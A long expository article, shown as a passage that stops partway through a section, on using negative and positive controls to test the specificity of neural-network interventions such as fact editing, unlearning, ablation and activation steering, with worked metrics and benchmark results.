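# Negative controls for targeted interventions on neural networks

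## What a negative control is and what it tests in a neural network

A negative control is a test that should show no effect. A biologist who adds a drug to a dish of cells will usually treat a second dish with the solvent alone. If the cells die in both dishes, the drug probably didn't kill them. Researchers who alter neural networks need the same kind of check.

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training sets its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds. For each input, the model computes activations, intermediate numbers that pass from layer to layer until it produces an output. A targeted intervention is a change to the weights or activations that is meant to alter one fact, skill or behaviour and nothing else. Researchers can check the intended change fairly easily by asking the model a relevant question and reading its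 answer. They can't test everything else the model can do, so they use negative controls to test a sample of it.

### Five kinds of intervention

Fact editing changes a few weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) represents a fact as a triple, such as (Rome, "is located in", Italy), and defines the goal as storing the new triple without changing the model's other knowledge. In an example from *ALOE* (2026), an edit to someone's birthplace should also change the model's answers to rewordings of the question, but not its answer about the person's employer. Researchers who work on fact editing often call this locality. The general term is specificity, the degree to which an intervention changes only its target.

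*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. Most optimisation-based methods adjust the weights using two penalties at once, one for remembering the forget set and one for getting worse on the retain set. But unlearning is meant to preserve much more than any retain set a researcher can write down. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) says it should preserve every fact disjoint from the target.

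Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes three steps: choose a concept, compute a steering direction for it (for instance by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love"), and add that direction at chosen layers as the model generates text. Steering is implicitly supposed to leave the model's knowledge, fluency and other habits intact.

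Ablation switches off a component, such as an attention head, one of the units that carry information between positions in a text. Researchers set the component's activity to zero or, as in one experiment in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), to its average over a set of inputs. They usually do this to explain how the network performs a task. If performance on the task falls, the component seems to matter for it. It is easy to overlook that performance on other tasks must also stay the same, because a component that every task depends on doesn't explain any one of them in particular.

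Circuit editing changes a circuit, a small set of components that researchers believe carry out one computation together. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) edits the circuits behind patterns of reasoning and scores the result partly on locality. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), an edit to a named component "leaves other components' targets alone". *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) gives some reason to check such claims. It compared 200 circuits from GPT-2 Large, each found for a separate case, and they shared far more components than random sets of the same size. The paper treats this overlap as a chance to reuse circuits and save effort, but it also means that editing one circuit changes components that other circuits contain.

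### Negative controls in epidemiology

The most developed account of negative controls comes from epidemiology, where researchers often cannot assign a treatment and have to compare people who took it with people who did not. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term in that field in 2010. They borrowed the idea from laboratory practice, where experimenters leave out or neutralise a key ingredient, or measure something that the treatment cannot affect (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026, *Negative controls and how to use them*). They accordingly distinguished negative control outcomes, which the exposure under study does not cause, from negative control exposures, which do not cause the outcome under study.

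Influenza vaccination gives the standard example of a control outcome. Many observational studies had reported that vaccinated older people were much less likely to die during the influenza season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over across eight years and also looked at deaths outside the season, when the vaccine has little or nothing to prevent. Vaccinated people had 0.56 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people during the season, and 0.39 times the risk before it began. The apparent benefit was largest before the virus arrived, probably because healthier people were more willing or able to get vaccinated. This bias was large enough to account for the whole association during the season, and adjusting for recorded diagnoses did not remove it. The vaccine may still work, but this comparison could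 not measure how well. Nearly half of the studies reviewed in *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* also showed a significant "effect" outside the season, even after adjustment.

*Long-term neurologic outcomes of COVID-19* used a control exposure. It compared people who had received an influenza vaccine on even-numbered days of the month with people who had received one on odd-numbered days, with more than half a million in each group. Whether the date is odd or even cannot plausibly affect anyone's nervous system, so a difference between the groups would have suggested a fault in the method.

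Bots and colleagues give two conditions for a valid control. The control must have no causal link to the variable it is tested against, and it must be subject to the same biases as the variable it replaces. Deaths before the influenza season meet the second condition well, because whatever makes vaccinated people healthier in January makes them healthier in September too.

### Carrying the idea over to networks

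Both kinds of control have a counterpart in a neural network. A control outcome corresponds to a control population, a set of inputs or behaviours that the intervention should leave unchanged. For the birthplace edit, the question about the person's employer is a near control because it is closely related to the target population, the inputs that the edit should change. A question about the boiling point of water would be a distant control. A control exposure corresponds to a control intervention, a sham or random change that is comparable to the real one but should not produce the target effect. For example, *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares a direction that switches the model's language with random directions of the same length. This control is matched to the real intervention for size, and a later section discusses how good that match is.

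The analogy with epidemiology weakens because the experimenter controls the intervention on a network. An epidemiologist chooses a control outcome that the exposure cannot cause, so an association between the two is a sign of confounding, some hidden difference between the groups. In a network, the experimenter runs the same inputs through the model with and without the change, so no such difference can explain the result. If the model gets the employer wrong after a birthplace edit, the edit caused the error. The control tests whether the edit's effect on the target is specific or just one part of a general disturbance. Epidemiologists assume that the exposure does not affect the control outcome, whereas the claim that an edit does not affect the control population is the hypothesis being tested.

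The condition about shared bias still has a loose equivalent, which is that a control population should be about as easy to disturb as the target. Simple, heavily practised questions may survive an edit that degrades the model quite broadly, making an imprecise edit look precise. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 epidemiological papers with negative controls, only 4.3% of which explained why the control should share the biases of the variable it stood in for.

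Selection can also reintroduce the kind of bias found in observational studies. Researchers often pick a component because it had the largest effect on some set of examples, and part of that effect will be luck. They usually correct for this by picking the component on one set of examples and measuring its effect on another.

### Crossing the two controls

With one control population and one control intervention there are four measurements: the target and the control population, each under the real and the control intervention. Write T for the loss on the target and C for the loss on the control population. The specific effect is then

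```
specific effect = (T_real − C_real) − (T_sham − C_sham)
```

where "sham" marks the control intervention. Two invented examples show what the formula does. In both, a researcher makes an edit that should remove one skill, and for comparison makes a random edit of the same size. All figures are percentage points of accuracy lost.

| Invented example | Edit | Loss on target | Loss on control | Difference |
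|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow edit | real | 60 | 4 | 56 |
| | random | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Blunt edit | real | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| | random | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The narrow edit has a specific effect of 56 − 1 = 55 points, and the blunt edit has a specific effect of 10 − 5 = 5 points. A paper that gave only the loss on the target would report 60 points for both edits.

The formula is a difference in differences, a method that economists and epidemiologists use to compare changes across groups. Sofer, Richardson and colleagues (2016), in *On negative outcome control of unobserved confounding as a generalization of difference-in-differences*, describe negative control outcomes as a more general form of the same reasoning. The method rests on an assumption wherever it is used. For networks, the assumption is that the random edit disturbs the model about as much as the real edit does, apart from the real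 edit's intended effect. The random edit then shows how differently the two populations respond to disturbance alone. If the random edit is much gentler, the subtraction removes too little of that difference.

The specific effect alone also doesn't show how much collateral damage (unwanted change in the control population) an edit does. Suppose a third invented edit lowers the score by 90 points on the target and 35 on the control, while a random edit lowers each by 5. Its specific effect is 55 points, the same as for the narrow edit, but it does nearly nine times as much collateral damage. It seems better to report all four measurements alongside the specific effect.

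Specificity can also be measured as a ratio. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, defines it as the size of an edit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the sizes of its effects on the target and all the control behaviours. On the invented figures, the narrow edit scores 60/64, or 0.94, and the blunt edit 60/110, or 0.55. But the nearly harmless random edit in the first example also scores 0.55 (6/11), so the ratio has to be read alongside the raw losses. The survey recommends both kinds of control, as separate steps: a comparison with random components of matched size, and a test on behaviours other than the target.

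A control population is needed as well as a control intervention, because the intervention alone cannot show whether a component matters to one task or to everything. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) selected the five attention heads in the small model GPT-2 whose removal most hurt its ability to continue a repeated sequence of words. On fresh examples, removing them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), while removing random sets of five heads lowered it by 0.029 on average. None of 1,000 random sets did as much damage. But removing the chosen heads also hurt arithmetic, the control population, about two thirds as much, which weakens the evidence that they specialise in copying. The difference in damage between the two tasks was 0.139 nats for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random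 ones, a specific effect of 0.128. About 8% of the random sets matched or beat the chosen heads on that difference (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

A control population by itself cannot show whether the target task is fragile. Some tasks collapse under almost any disturbance, and a sturdier control task will not reveal this. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), ablating selected heads in the model OLMo 1B lowered performance by 80.5 points on a "successor" task, in which the model names the next item in a series. Ablating random heads lowered it by 57.5 points. A researcher who checked only whether another task held up might have attributed the whole 80.5-point drop to the selected heads. For a different model and task in the same paper, ablating random heads lowered performance by about half a point, so fragility varies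 a great deal and researchers have to measure it case by case.

One random edit is rarely enough for this because results vary from one random edit to another. In the OLMo case, the standard deviation across ten draws was 18.1 points. Epidemiologists have the same problem. Bots and colleagues describe a method from Schuemie and colleagues that pools dozens of negative controls (37 in one application, 67 in another) to estimate how large an apparent effect tends to be when there is no real one. Huang's 1,000 random sets of heads serve much the same purpose.

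### Positive controls

All of these checks can pass simply because the test is too weak to detect anything. A positive control, a case where an effect is known to exist, guards against this by showing that the test can detect an effect. *Method Validity*, a chapter from the health-data research collaboration OHDSI, treats both positive and negative controls as research questions whose answers are already known. The COVID-19 study used fatigue, an established consequence of the disease, as a positive control, and its method found the association.

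Huang's arithmetic task shows why an experiment on a network needs a positive control. GPT-2 answered none of the arithmetic questions correctly before the ablation, so its accuracy could not fall, and an experimenter measuring accuracy would have recorded perfect specificity whatever the ablation did. Huang used log-probability, which could still change. Even when a score can fall, the absence of a significant change is weaker evidence of specificity than it may seem, for reasons covered under the proposed standards. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether language models can report on their own computation, the positive control is a model trained to make such reports. If the test missed the ability in that model, failing to find it in other models would be little evidence that they lack it.

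Positive controls can themselves fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tried one in four settings, two layers in each of two models, by ablating directions that ought to matter for predicting a particular concept. In the smaller model, the test detected the effect 79% of the time at one layer and every time at the other. In the larger model, the ablation damaged the concept less than everything else in 19% of cases at one layer and 93% at the other. The expected effect was therefore not reliably present, and the paper set those two settings aside. A test that detects the complete loss of a skill may still miss a loss of four points, so a positive control is most informative when its effect is about as small as the damage a researcher would want to rule out.

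## Editing one fact and testing the facts around it

A fact edit replaces the object of a (subject, relation, object) triple and keeps the subject and relation. For example, it might replace Seattle with Paris in (Space Needle, "is in the city of", Seattle). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) and a dataset for testing it. Many later methods build on ROME.

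### How an edit changes the weights

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes separate activations for each one. Meng and colleagues first looked for where the model recalls a fact. They ran a prompt normally, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually made the correct answer much less probable. In the noisy run, they restored individual activations to their values from the normal run. Restoring one in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, often recovered much of the lost probability.

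ROME therefore changes one weight matrix, W, in one middle layer. It treats the matrix as a lookup table, in which a vector standing for the subject (the key) goes in and a vector carrying facts about the subject (the value) comes out. The edit has three steps:

1. Compute the subject's key, k*, by averaging activations at the last token of its name over a set of short random texts that end with the name.
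2. Search for a value, v*, that makes the model predict the new object. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to what it was, so that the subject remains the same kind of thing.
3. Change W so that k* produces v*, with the smallest possible squared error on the other keys and values.

The third step has an exact solution, and the same algebra gives the side effect on everything else that passes through the matrix. Let C be a matrix that summarises how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. The output for any other key k then moves by

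```
(v* − W k*) × (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)
```

When k equals k*, the fraction is 1 and the edit takes full effect. If another subject's key resembles k*, the fraction might be 0.3, and that subject would receive 30% of the change. Most unrelated subjects should have fractions near zero, so a control that uses them is easy to pass.

### CounterFact and its scores

This is roughly why Meng and colleagues did not choose their control questions at random. Their dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 false statements for an editor to insert. Each comes with "neighbourhood prompts" about other subjects that share the original answer. For an edit to the Eiffel Tower's city, these might ask about the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. One record changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English:

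| Type of prompt | Example | The edited model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | English |
| Paraphrase | Danielle Darrieux, a native (after an unrelated sentence) | English |
| Neighbourhood | The native language of Montesquieu is | French |
| Neighbourhood | Michel Rocard is a native speaker of | French |

The efficacy score is the share of edit prompts on which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score is the same share for rewordings of those prompts, and it measures generalisation. The neighbourhood score measures locality, as the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the model still gives the old answer the higher probability.

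On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy, 96.4% for paraphrases and 75.4% for neighbours. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new fact) also scored 100% for efficacy, but only 40.4% for neighbours. The baseline for neighbours, the control population, is the unedited model's score of 78.1%, so ROME lowered the score by 2.7 points and fine-tuning lowered it by 37.7.

The same paper shows that a control far from the edited fact can miss damage to neighbouring facts. In zsRE, an older question-answering dataset, the control for each edit is a single fact drawn at random. The unedited model scored 24.2% on this control, and all the editors scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. Fine-tuning lowered the score by one point on this control but by nearly 38 points on the neighbours.

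CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts also turned out to be too easy. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, put the edited statement before each prompt, so that the model read that Darrieux's mother tongue was English just before the question about Montesquieu. On GPT-J, ROME's neighbourhood score fell from 0.79 to 0.33. The unedited model's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, because the extra sentence is itself distracting. Subtracting that 0.20 leaves a drop of 0.26 that the prompt alone does not explain. The corresponding figure for a constrained form of fine-tuning is only 0.05. This method had tied with ROME on the original prompts but scored much higher on the harder ones.

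### Scoring answers and scoring distributions

All the scores so far compare the model's output with a stored answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that this is the wrong comparison, because locality concerns whether the model has changed and not whether it is right. They examine three answer-based scores:

- Exact match asks whether the model generates the stored answer word for word.
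- Token match supplies the stored answer along with the question and counts how many of its tokens the model would have ranked first.
- Candidate comparison is CounterFact's test of the old answer against the new one.

The first two work badly on zsRE even before any edit. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave a reply that agreed with the stored answer on about 33% of 2,000 control questions. On those questions, exact match was 0.5%, because the model rarely used the stored wording. Token match was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest. It barely separates facts the model has from facts it lacks, so it is a poor test of whether an edit has destroyed one. Token match stays high on the rest because some tokens are easy to guess from the other words in the answer. For example, almost any model will predict "Technology" after "Massachusetts Institute of".

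The alternative is to compare the model's predictions before and after the edit, with no stored answer. The KL divergence does this across the whole vocabulary. If P(w) is the probability of the next token w before the edit and P*(w) its probability afterwards, then

```
KL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P*(w) )
```

which is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose, as an invented example, that an unedited model gives Montesquieu's language as French with probability 0.8, English with 0.1 and something else with 0.1, and that an edit shifts these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. French is still ahead of English, so the neighbourhood score records no damage. The KL divergence is about 0.24 nats. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues had already proposed this measure in 2023. Liu and colleagues add top-k overlap, the share of the k most likely next tokens that are the same before and after. Top-1 overlap is then simply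 the share of questions on which the model's first choice of token has not changed.

To compare the measures, they varied how strongly an editor protects other knowledge. The editor was MEMIT, an extension of ROME that spreads many edits over several layers. In simplified form it chooses a weight change Δ that minimises

```
Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖²  +  λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²
```

The first sum runs over the facts to edit, with mᵢ as the desired output for each. The second runs over keys from background text, which serve much like a retain set in unlearning. A larger λ should reduce collateral damage. The results below are for 2,000 simultaneous zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All scores except KL are percentages.

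| λ | Exact match | Token match | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.0 | 38.6 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.5 × 10⁶ | 0.3 | 41.1 | 0.92 | 49.5 |
| 1.5 × 10⁵ | 5.8 | 46.5 | 3.94 | 17.0 |
| 1.5 × 10⁴ (usual) | 6.4 | 45.8 | 4.78 | 13.2 |
| 1.5 × 10³ | 4.0 | 39.1 | 5.02 | 5.6 |
| 1.5 × 10² | 0.8 | 23.9 | 4.76 | 4.5 |

As the penalty weakens from the strongest setting to the usual one, both answer-based scores rise while top-1 overlap falls from 49.5% to 13.2%. A researcher who saw only the answer-based scores in this range would conclude that weaker protection preserves more knowledge. With still weaker penalties, the answer-based scores fall too. The row for 1.5 × 10³ may be the most worrying, because token match is almost the same as for the unedited model even though the first-choice token has changed on more than 94% of the control questions.

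It is less clear how much knowledge the model lost. Exact match may have risen because 2,000 edits in a question-and-answer format taught the model to reply in that format. That would also explain part of the fall in top-1 overlap, since a model that used to begin "The answer is" and now begins with the answer itself has changed its first token without losing a fact. Liu and colleagues measure only the prediction that directly follows the question, and they acknowledge that this leaves out longer-range dependencies and other valid continuations. The effect was also much milder with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and edits from a version of CounterFact, where top-1 overlap was 76.8% at the usual λ.

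Their case for the new measures rests partly on how closely each one follows λ. This test seems to favour distribution-based measures from the start, because the penalty and the measures both reward staying close to the old model. In a second test, which doesn't depend on λ, they ranked ten editing methods on each of two datasets and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama, τ averaged 0.10 for the answer-based scores and 0.82 for top-k overlap and KL divergence. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison between methods. On zsRE, AlphaEdit beat MEMIT on token match (45.3% to 43.3%) but lost on top-1 overlap (32.6% to 46.0%).

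Consistent rankings show that a measure is reliable, but it could still be measuring a change of format. It seems best to detect change with a distribution-based measure, then check the model's answers to questions it got right before the edit to see what kind of change occurred. Some editors now also train on distribution-based measures. *KLOD* (2026), for example, keeps the model's non-target predictions close to those of the unedited model during the edit. The control questions for such an editor have to be different from the ones used in training.

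### Which control questions separate the methods

Even a good measure of locality is of little use on questions that no edit would affect. Researchers who edit whole passages of text rather than single triples had measured locality with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, point out that even the worst editing method in earlier work on Llama2-7B-Chat scored within 1.2% of the unedited model on this test. They built three control sets: Wikipedia passages related to the edit but sharing none of its facts, random passages, and simple unrelated facts.

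They then compared each edited model's replies with its replies before the edit. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, word overlap with the old replies ranged from 47.9 out of 100 for ROME to 63.1 for AlphaEdit. Part of this wider spread must come from the scoring, because rewording a reply lowers its overlap score, while a multiple-choice answer can only be right or wrong. Scores for similarity of meaning were closer together, ranging from 78.5 to 86.2. MMLU is still a reasonable check that an edit has not severely damaged the model, but it is little help in choosing between editing methods.

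The results also show that a high average can hide damage. On word-overlap scores, the fine-tuning recipe that Xiong and colleagues recommend had the best average across success, generalisation and locality (82.4), but the second-lowest locality of the seven methods (50.0). Meng and colleagues had combined their three scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down much further than it does an ordinary average.

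Control questions can resemble the edited fact in several ways. CounterFact keeps the relation and changes the subject. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, kept the subject and changed the relation. For example, after correcting the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, they asked who its chief executive was. They tested seven editing methods on three models, using only facts that the model got wrong before the edit, and counted how often the answers to the control questions stayed the same. On two of the models, five of the seven methods left fewer than 40% of these answers unchanged.

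They compared their charts of efficacy and locality and found no noticeable correlation between the two. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate memory, generally had the highest efficacy of the seven methods but the lowest locality on Llama2-7B, so a high success rate on the target did not guarantee low collateral damage. Seven methods are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and their ranking on locality also changed from model to model.

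A third kind of close control shares its output with the edited case. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes edits that stop a model from reciting memorised text. Its nearest controls are other contexts in which the same tokens are the right continuation, followed by random contexts, scored by KL divergence, and then general benchmarks. *CounterMoral* (2026) extends CounterFact's design to moral judgements, using ten neighbouring scenarios per edit to test whether a changed judgement spreads to other situations. Its "neighbourhood score" counts unwanted changes, so a high score is bad, unlike in CounterFact, where a high score is good.

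### Facts that ought to change

The main objection to all these scores is that some related facts ought to change. Suppose an edit moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome:

| Question | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|
| What country is the Louvre in? | Changes to Italy |
| In what city does the Mona Lisa hang? | Changes to Rome |
| In what city is the Champs-Élysées? | Stays Paris |
| Who designed the Louvre's glass pyramid? | Stays I. M. Pei |
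| What garden is next to the Louvre? | Unclear |

The first two questions belong to the target population even though the edit does not mention Italy or the Mona Lisa. If a researcher uses them as controls, a model that still places the Mona Lisa in Paris scores higher on locality because the edit failed to spread. CounterFact can include this error because it selects neighbours that share the old answer and does not remove those whose answer depends on the edited fact. Distribution-based measures make the problem worse because they count every change as damage, including correct ones.

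Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these required changes ripple effects. For each of 54 relations, they listed by hand the other relations that depend on it. For example, changing someone's mother may also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. Facts about the same subject that are not on the list should stay the same. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has four tests for facts that should change and two for facts that should not. It uses only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit.

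ROME scored 37.6% on RippleEdits' control questions about the same subject with GPT-2 XL, averaged over three sets of edits. A perfectly specific edit would score 100%. This is far worse than the loss of 2.7 points on CounterFact's neighbours with the same method and model. The two tests use different edits, and RippleEdits is stricter because the model has to produce the answer, not just prefer it to one alternative. But the formula for ROME's side effects gives reason to expect a gap. A question about Darrieux's birthplace uses nearly the same key as the edit, so it receives nearly all of the change, while questions about Montesquieu receive only a fraction because his key is different.

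More recent methods have the same problem. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, and the edits broke 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Facts whose keys were closer to the edited fact's key broke more often. They also checked the labels for which facts should change and which should stay the same, using 200 edits from each of three datasets. About 95% of the facts labelled as fixed should have stayed fixed, and about 90% of the sets of related facts contained no error. Labels this accurate are good enough to detect damage on that scale, but not a difference of a few percentage points between two editors.

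For some questions, an edit doesn't determine whether the answer should change. The Tuileries Garden is next to the Louvre in Paris. If the Louvre is in Rome, either the garden has moved too or the two are no longer neighbours. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that such cases are common. Learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots would not tell anyone which country they share, and an instruction to place the Space Needle in London comes with no source or context to help interpret it. They trained small models from scratch on artificial data so that they could calculate how much each belief should change. That isn't possible with an ordinary model, but a researcher can state the boundary in advance and leave the undetermined questions out of both populations.

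Even a well-drawn boundary reflects human ideas about which facts are related. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted ripple effects mainly to correlations in the model's internal representations, which may not match those ideas. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a small version of GPT-2 to place the Louvre in Rome. When they then mentioned the Louvre in a prompt, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome".

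## Unlearning and the knowledge close to what is removed

Anyone who edits a fact has to decide which related facts should stay the same. Unlearning seems to avoid that decision because the forget set and the retain set draw the line. The usual objective combines a penalty for each:

```
minimise   −(loss on forget set) + λ × (loss on retain set)
```

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so the minus sign makes training worsen the model on the forget set. λ sets the weight of the retain loss. Researchers call this method gradient difference, or gradient ascent when it omits the second term. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the first term with one whose gradient shrinks as the model gets worse on the forget set. Some methods replace the retain loss with the KL divergence from the original model, which the previous section introduced as a measure of locality.

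The early benchmarks came with their own control populations. In TOFU, a model learns about fictional authors and then has to forget some of them. *SHRED* (2026) lists TOFU's controls as the remaining fictional authors, real authors, and facts about the world. WMDP targets hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, and papers that use it, such as *DUET* (2026), measure retention with MMLU. RWKU targets what a model knows about 200 famous people. Its controls include neighbouring facts and the tests of reasoning, truthfulness and fluency that Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) mention in *DUSK*.

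### Retain questions that the model has practised

A retain set used in training is a weak control because the model can memorize its answers while losing related facts. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* gives a clear example, in which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained to forget the 1986 Challenger disaster and the control questions covered closely related topics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

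| Model | Retain questions from training | New questions, equally close |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| After gradient difference | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| After NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 |

After NPO, the model's score on related topics nearly tripled on the training questions but fell by about two fifths on new ones, so testing only the training questions would have missed the loss of knowledge. With three of the six methods, the model lost four points or less on the new questions, although one of those three had mostly failed to make it forget the disaster.

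Most benchmarks for models that handle both images and text cannot detect the problem. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, reviewed eight of them and found that none held out test items for both the forget set and the retain set. Their benchmark, GEMMU, does this by testing on new pictures and reworded questions.

Even on held-out items, scores can move in opposite directions. After unlearning with gradient difference, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 48.5% of multiple-choice questions right on new pictures of retained things, down from 72.3%. Its score on fill-in-the-blank questions about the same things rose from 40.4% to 54.6%, probably because the retain set had taught it how to answer that kind of question. Gradient difference ranked first of the nine methods on GEMMU's overall average, which hides the fall in multiple-choice accuracy. GEMMU's test pictures also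 show the same landmarks, people and fruits as the training pictures, so they cannot reveal damage to things that the retain set leaves out. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* tests for such damage by keeping five whole groups of topics out of training.

If the data are split at random, the forget and retain sets can overlap. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, found that MMBench, a collection of questions about images, has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 unique questions. A random split puts about half of the forget questions in the retain set as well. The method then has to make the model both forget and remember the same questions, and the control population contains part of the target.

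### Damage at increasing distance

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* sorts its retain questions into 16 tiers by how close their topics are to the target. The nearest tier covers other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. After NPO, accuracy fell by 28 points on that tier, about 15 on the next five tiers and about 10 on the remaining ten. It fell by one point on general knowledge. All six methods did badly on the nearest tier. The original model got 44% of those questions right, and four of the methods reduced this to zero.

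Unlearning can also damage knowledge that resembles the target only in form or wording. The same benchmark includes a question about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres, because it has the same form as a question about how long after liftoff the shuttle Challenger broke apart. Gradient difference lowered accuracy from 36% to 6% on questions of this kind, and from 70% to 42% on questions that only shared a word with the target, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep.

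Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, measured how damage from unlearning spreads, using 100 forget sets of 50 Wikipedia passages each, drawn from ten subject domains. They unlearned each set separately and compared the resulting model with the original at three levels: the forget set itself, where the loss is intended; other passages from the same domain; and passages from the other nine domains.

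Their main measure is perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. A model would score a perplexity of 10 if it split its probability evenly among ten tokens at every step. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they also turned the passages into multiple-choice questions.

| Level | Perplexity, after ÷ before | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 9.3 |
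| Same domain | 3.49 | 3.6 |
| Other domains | 2.31 | 2.9 |

To express how much damage leaks out of the forget set, Su and colleagues divide one logarithm by another:

```
leak = log(perplexity ratio on control) / log(perplexity ratio on forget set)
```

A leak of 0 means the control population is unaffected, and a leak of 1 means it was damaged as much as the target. The formula gives 0.78 for the same domain and 0.52 for other domains when applied to the averages in the table. The same comparison on accuracy gives 0.39 and 0.31, so unlearning looks roughly twice as specific when the test is answering questions. The difference in accuracy between near and distant passages is only 0.7 points, which is too small to say much about on its own. Perplexity gives better evidence of a gradient, because average damage fell from level to level in all six combinations of three methods and two models.

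The unlearning in these results is fairly crude, because gradient ascent has no retain loss to protect other knowledge. The two other methods, NPO and UNDIAL (which trains a model on an adjusted version of its own predictions), did much less damage but also caused much less forgetting, raising perplexity on the forget set by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65. The "distant" passages also come from Wikipedia, so part of their loss could be due to damage to the model's ability to predict encyclopaedic prose in general.

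Su and colleagues then tried to predict the leak before any unlearning. They gave standard regression models 80 features of the two sets of text, such as their length, their variety and the distance between their centres in an embedding space. That distance was the strongest single predictor. On a domain not used to fit the regressions, the best regression for each method and model explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in leak. These figures are optimistic, because the best regression was chosen by its score on that same domain. For gradient ascent on the model Qwen2.5-7B, the figure ranged from 26% to 75% depending on the type of regression.

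The paper's figures for how well the predictions rank the cases also conflict. In one place it gives a rank correlation of at least 0.86 for UNDIAL on both models, and in another it gives 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama. Even at the lower correlation, the predictions would help a researcher decide where to put control questions, but they would be much too weak to replace testing the model afterwards.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) also finds that retained items closer to the forget set lose more. At least one result fits this pattern poorly. In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used gradient ascent to remove five facts about each of 20 invented TOFU authors. The model had also learned five other facts about each author that were not in the request. Its average probability for the right answer fell from almost 1 to 0.31 for the requested facts, 0.62 for the other facts about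 the same authors and 0.66 for facts about different authors. Among the retained facts, being about the same author made hardly any difference, possibly because the model had learned all the authors together, in the same question-and-answer format, so none of them was really distant from the others.

Kim and colleagues regard the surviving facts as a failure, since someone who asks a company to delete their personal details probably wants all of them gone. A researcher testing specificity would want the same facts to survive. Whether they are a near control or a missed part of the target depends on what the request was meant to cover.

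### A model that never saw the data

All the comparisons so far use the original model as the reference. The alternative is to train a second model from scratch without the forget set and compare the unlearned model with that. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) uses this comparison to define collateral forgetting as a loss on examples outside the forget set that retraining would have avoided. If the retrained model also gets a picture wrong, the loss comes from deleting the data rather than from the unlearning method.

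Their first example uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They unlearned the 9s by two methods, gradient ascent and random labelling, which trains the model on the images of 9s with arbitrary labels. Under both methods, the digits that the network represented more like a 9 lost more accuracy relative to retraining without the 9s.

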